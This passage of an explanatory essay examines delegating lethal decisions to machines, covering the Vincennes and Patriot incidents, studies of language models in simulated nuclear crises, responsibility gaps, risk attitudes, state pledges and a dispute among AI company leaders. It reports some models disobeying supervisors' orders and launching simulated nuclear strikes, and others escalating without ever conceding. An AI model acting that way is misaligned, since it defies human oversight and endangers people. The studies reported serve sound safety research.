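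The Stark's crew failed to fire on a real attacker, and the Vincennes's crew shot down an airliner they mistook for one. Someone who studied only the Stark would train crews to fire sooner, rather than to wait, as the Vincennes alone would suggest. Memories of the Stark may well have made the Vincennes's crew readier to shoot, though we can't establish that from two cases.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

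During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the first case, the computer classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment to check with the wider network, so they fired. About ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

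The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The operators' apparent automation bias was therefore partly Army policy. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide and no independent information, so it could do little to catch the system's mistake.

The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near as many as 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war. A slower procedure might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let one of those missiles through, and we can't tell from two accidents which effect would have been larger.

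We know about Petrov, the Vincennes and the Patriots because something extraordinary happened. Nobody has a full count of the warnings that officers correctly dismissed or the aircraft that crews correctly let pass. These cases show how people and machines can fail, but we can't use them to calculate an error rate for either.

### Language models in simulated crises

Many language models favour inaction when they answer written moral dilemmas. Put in charge of a country with a rival, some behave very differently.

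In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

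| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two games. Both resulted from simulated accidents, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini's single case was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

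In the nine games without an explicit deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game it played against another model. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of them. In the 12 games with deadlines, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against the other two models. An emergency planner who had seen only the games without deadlines might have called the model too passive, and would have been badly wrong about what it would do as time ran out.

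Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from the effect of the story. The models were also playing a game that one side had to win, which may have encouraged them to treat concessions as defeat.

Nuclear use was far rarer in a larger study without repeated rounds. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios by international relations experts, in many variations, and asked every question five times. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

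The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some such differences may reflect the countries' real policies. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models.

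None of the options let a model ask for more information, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would wait sensibly or stall. It also has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite a separate study by Lamparth and colleagues of a US–China war game, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

Earlier experiments found sudden escalation too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues, in which eight simulated nations chose among 27 actions over 14 days. Every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. The 2025 paper reports that two simple, non-technical changes to that set-up substantially reduced escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes tests of 12 models by Xu and colleagues (2025). Some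 models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's recommendation. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

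Newer models have since replaced most of those in these experiments, and they may behave better or worse. The greater difficulty is that small changes in the set-up can change a model's behaviour a lot, so a developer could make a model more restrained in one war game and still not know what it would do in a crisis that nobody had simulated.

### Who answers for a delegated killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed a bus full of civilians because its software mistook them for soldiers, perhaps nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers would have warned that the weapon might make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted or controlled this one, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought it wrong to fight with weapons that leave nobody responsible for such deaths.

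One reply is that the commander chose to use a weapon she couldn't fully predict, and is responsible for taking that risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such weapons to other engineered products. Regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, builders have to meet that standard, and people know whom to hold to account if the bridge collapses. The comparison works best when somebody has set a standard for the weapon and tested it, and less well for a language model whose answers change from one run to the next.

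John Danaher has defended gaps in responsibility by pointing to tragic choices, in which a person does something terrible whichever option she takes. He suggests that handing some of these choices to machines could spare people a moral burden that they have no good way to carry. The commanders who feared years of second-guessing might find that attractive. But fear of having to answer for a death can also make a commander check whether the target is a bus, and delegating the decision might remove that reason for care.

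Keeping a person involved in a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone is held accountable for it. No court martial followed the Vincennes shooting, and the captain later received a medal for his service in command. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes a different failure, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine is blamed for a system they barely controlled. A Patriot operator with one minute to decide could easily be blamed this way.

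### Whose attitude to risk

Even if someone takes responsibility for the machine, it must still be programmed with an attitude to risk. Two captains can agree that an approaching aircraft has a 10% chance of being an airliner and still disagree about whether to fire. The philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether a machine acting on people's behalf should reflect the risk attitude of the individual it stands in for or that of the designers and regulators who are responsible for all the machines together.

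A coordinator handling one emergency and a designer setting a rule for many can reasonably choose differently. Suppose a rescue service can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A cautious coordinator could defensibly choose the certain rescue. Over 100 such emergencies, always making that choice saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves about 150 on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the gambles save fewer than 100 is below one in a thousand. The designer therefore has a strong reason to choose the gamble, even though caution seems sensible in each case.

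That reasoning holds only when there are many separate decisions whose results average out. Air defence meets this condition only partly, because identical software can make the same mistake in every battery. A nuclear launch doesn't meet it at all, because there would be no long series of wars over which good and bad results could balance.

Nuclear weapons also make it harder to say whose preferences the machine represents. A president might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse, and the people who would die in other countries have no say. Programming the machine in advance would settle for all of them which risks to accept, perhaps years before the crisis.

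### What governments have promised

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts certain systems from that review, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A person can therefore exercise "appropriate" judgement in advance, when deciding to switch the weapon on.

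The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Jensen and colleagues report that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes the first such agreement between the United States and China, which Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Peru in November 2024.

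Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning from the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

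Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A Patriot battery that fires automatically at one missile would break the broader version but probably not this one. Neither version defines "involved". People were involved in shooting down the Airbus and the Tornado, so a promise of human involvement means little unless it also covers how much time and information the people involved have.

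### The argument among AI companies

In the same month, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much broader kind of delegation. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The report's summary refers to a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

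Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman disagreed, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding the view his rivals were attacking. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), a Newsweek report, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that no gain in "efficiency or security" would justify a society giving up legitimate government or control over its future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing these rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, and Axios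 stood by its report.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern people, but he distinguishes this from letting it carry out tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that more freedom for AI in driving a car or designing a cancer drug is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives".

That distinction is easier to apply to emergency braking, which is a task, than to an order to clear a housing estate or launch a missile. Carrying out such an order is a task, but giving it is also an act of government, and it affects people who never agreed to let a machine decide.
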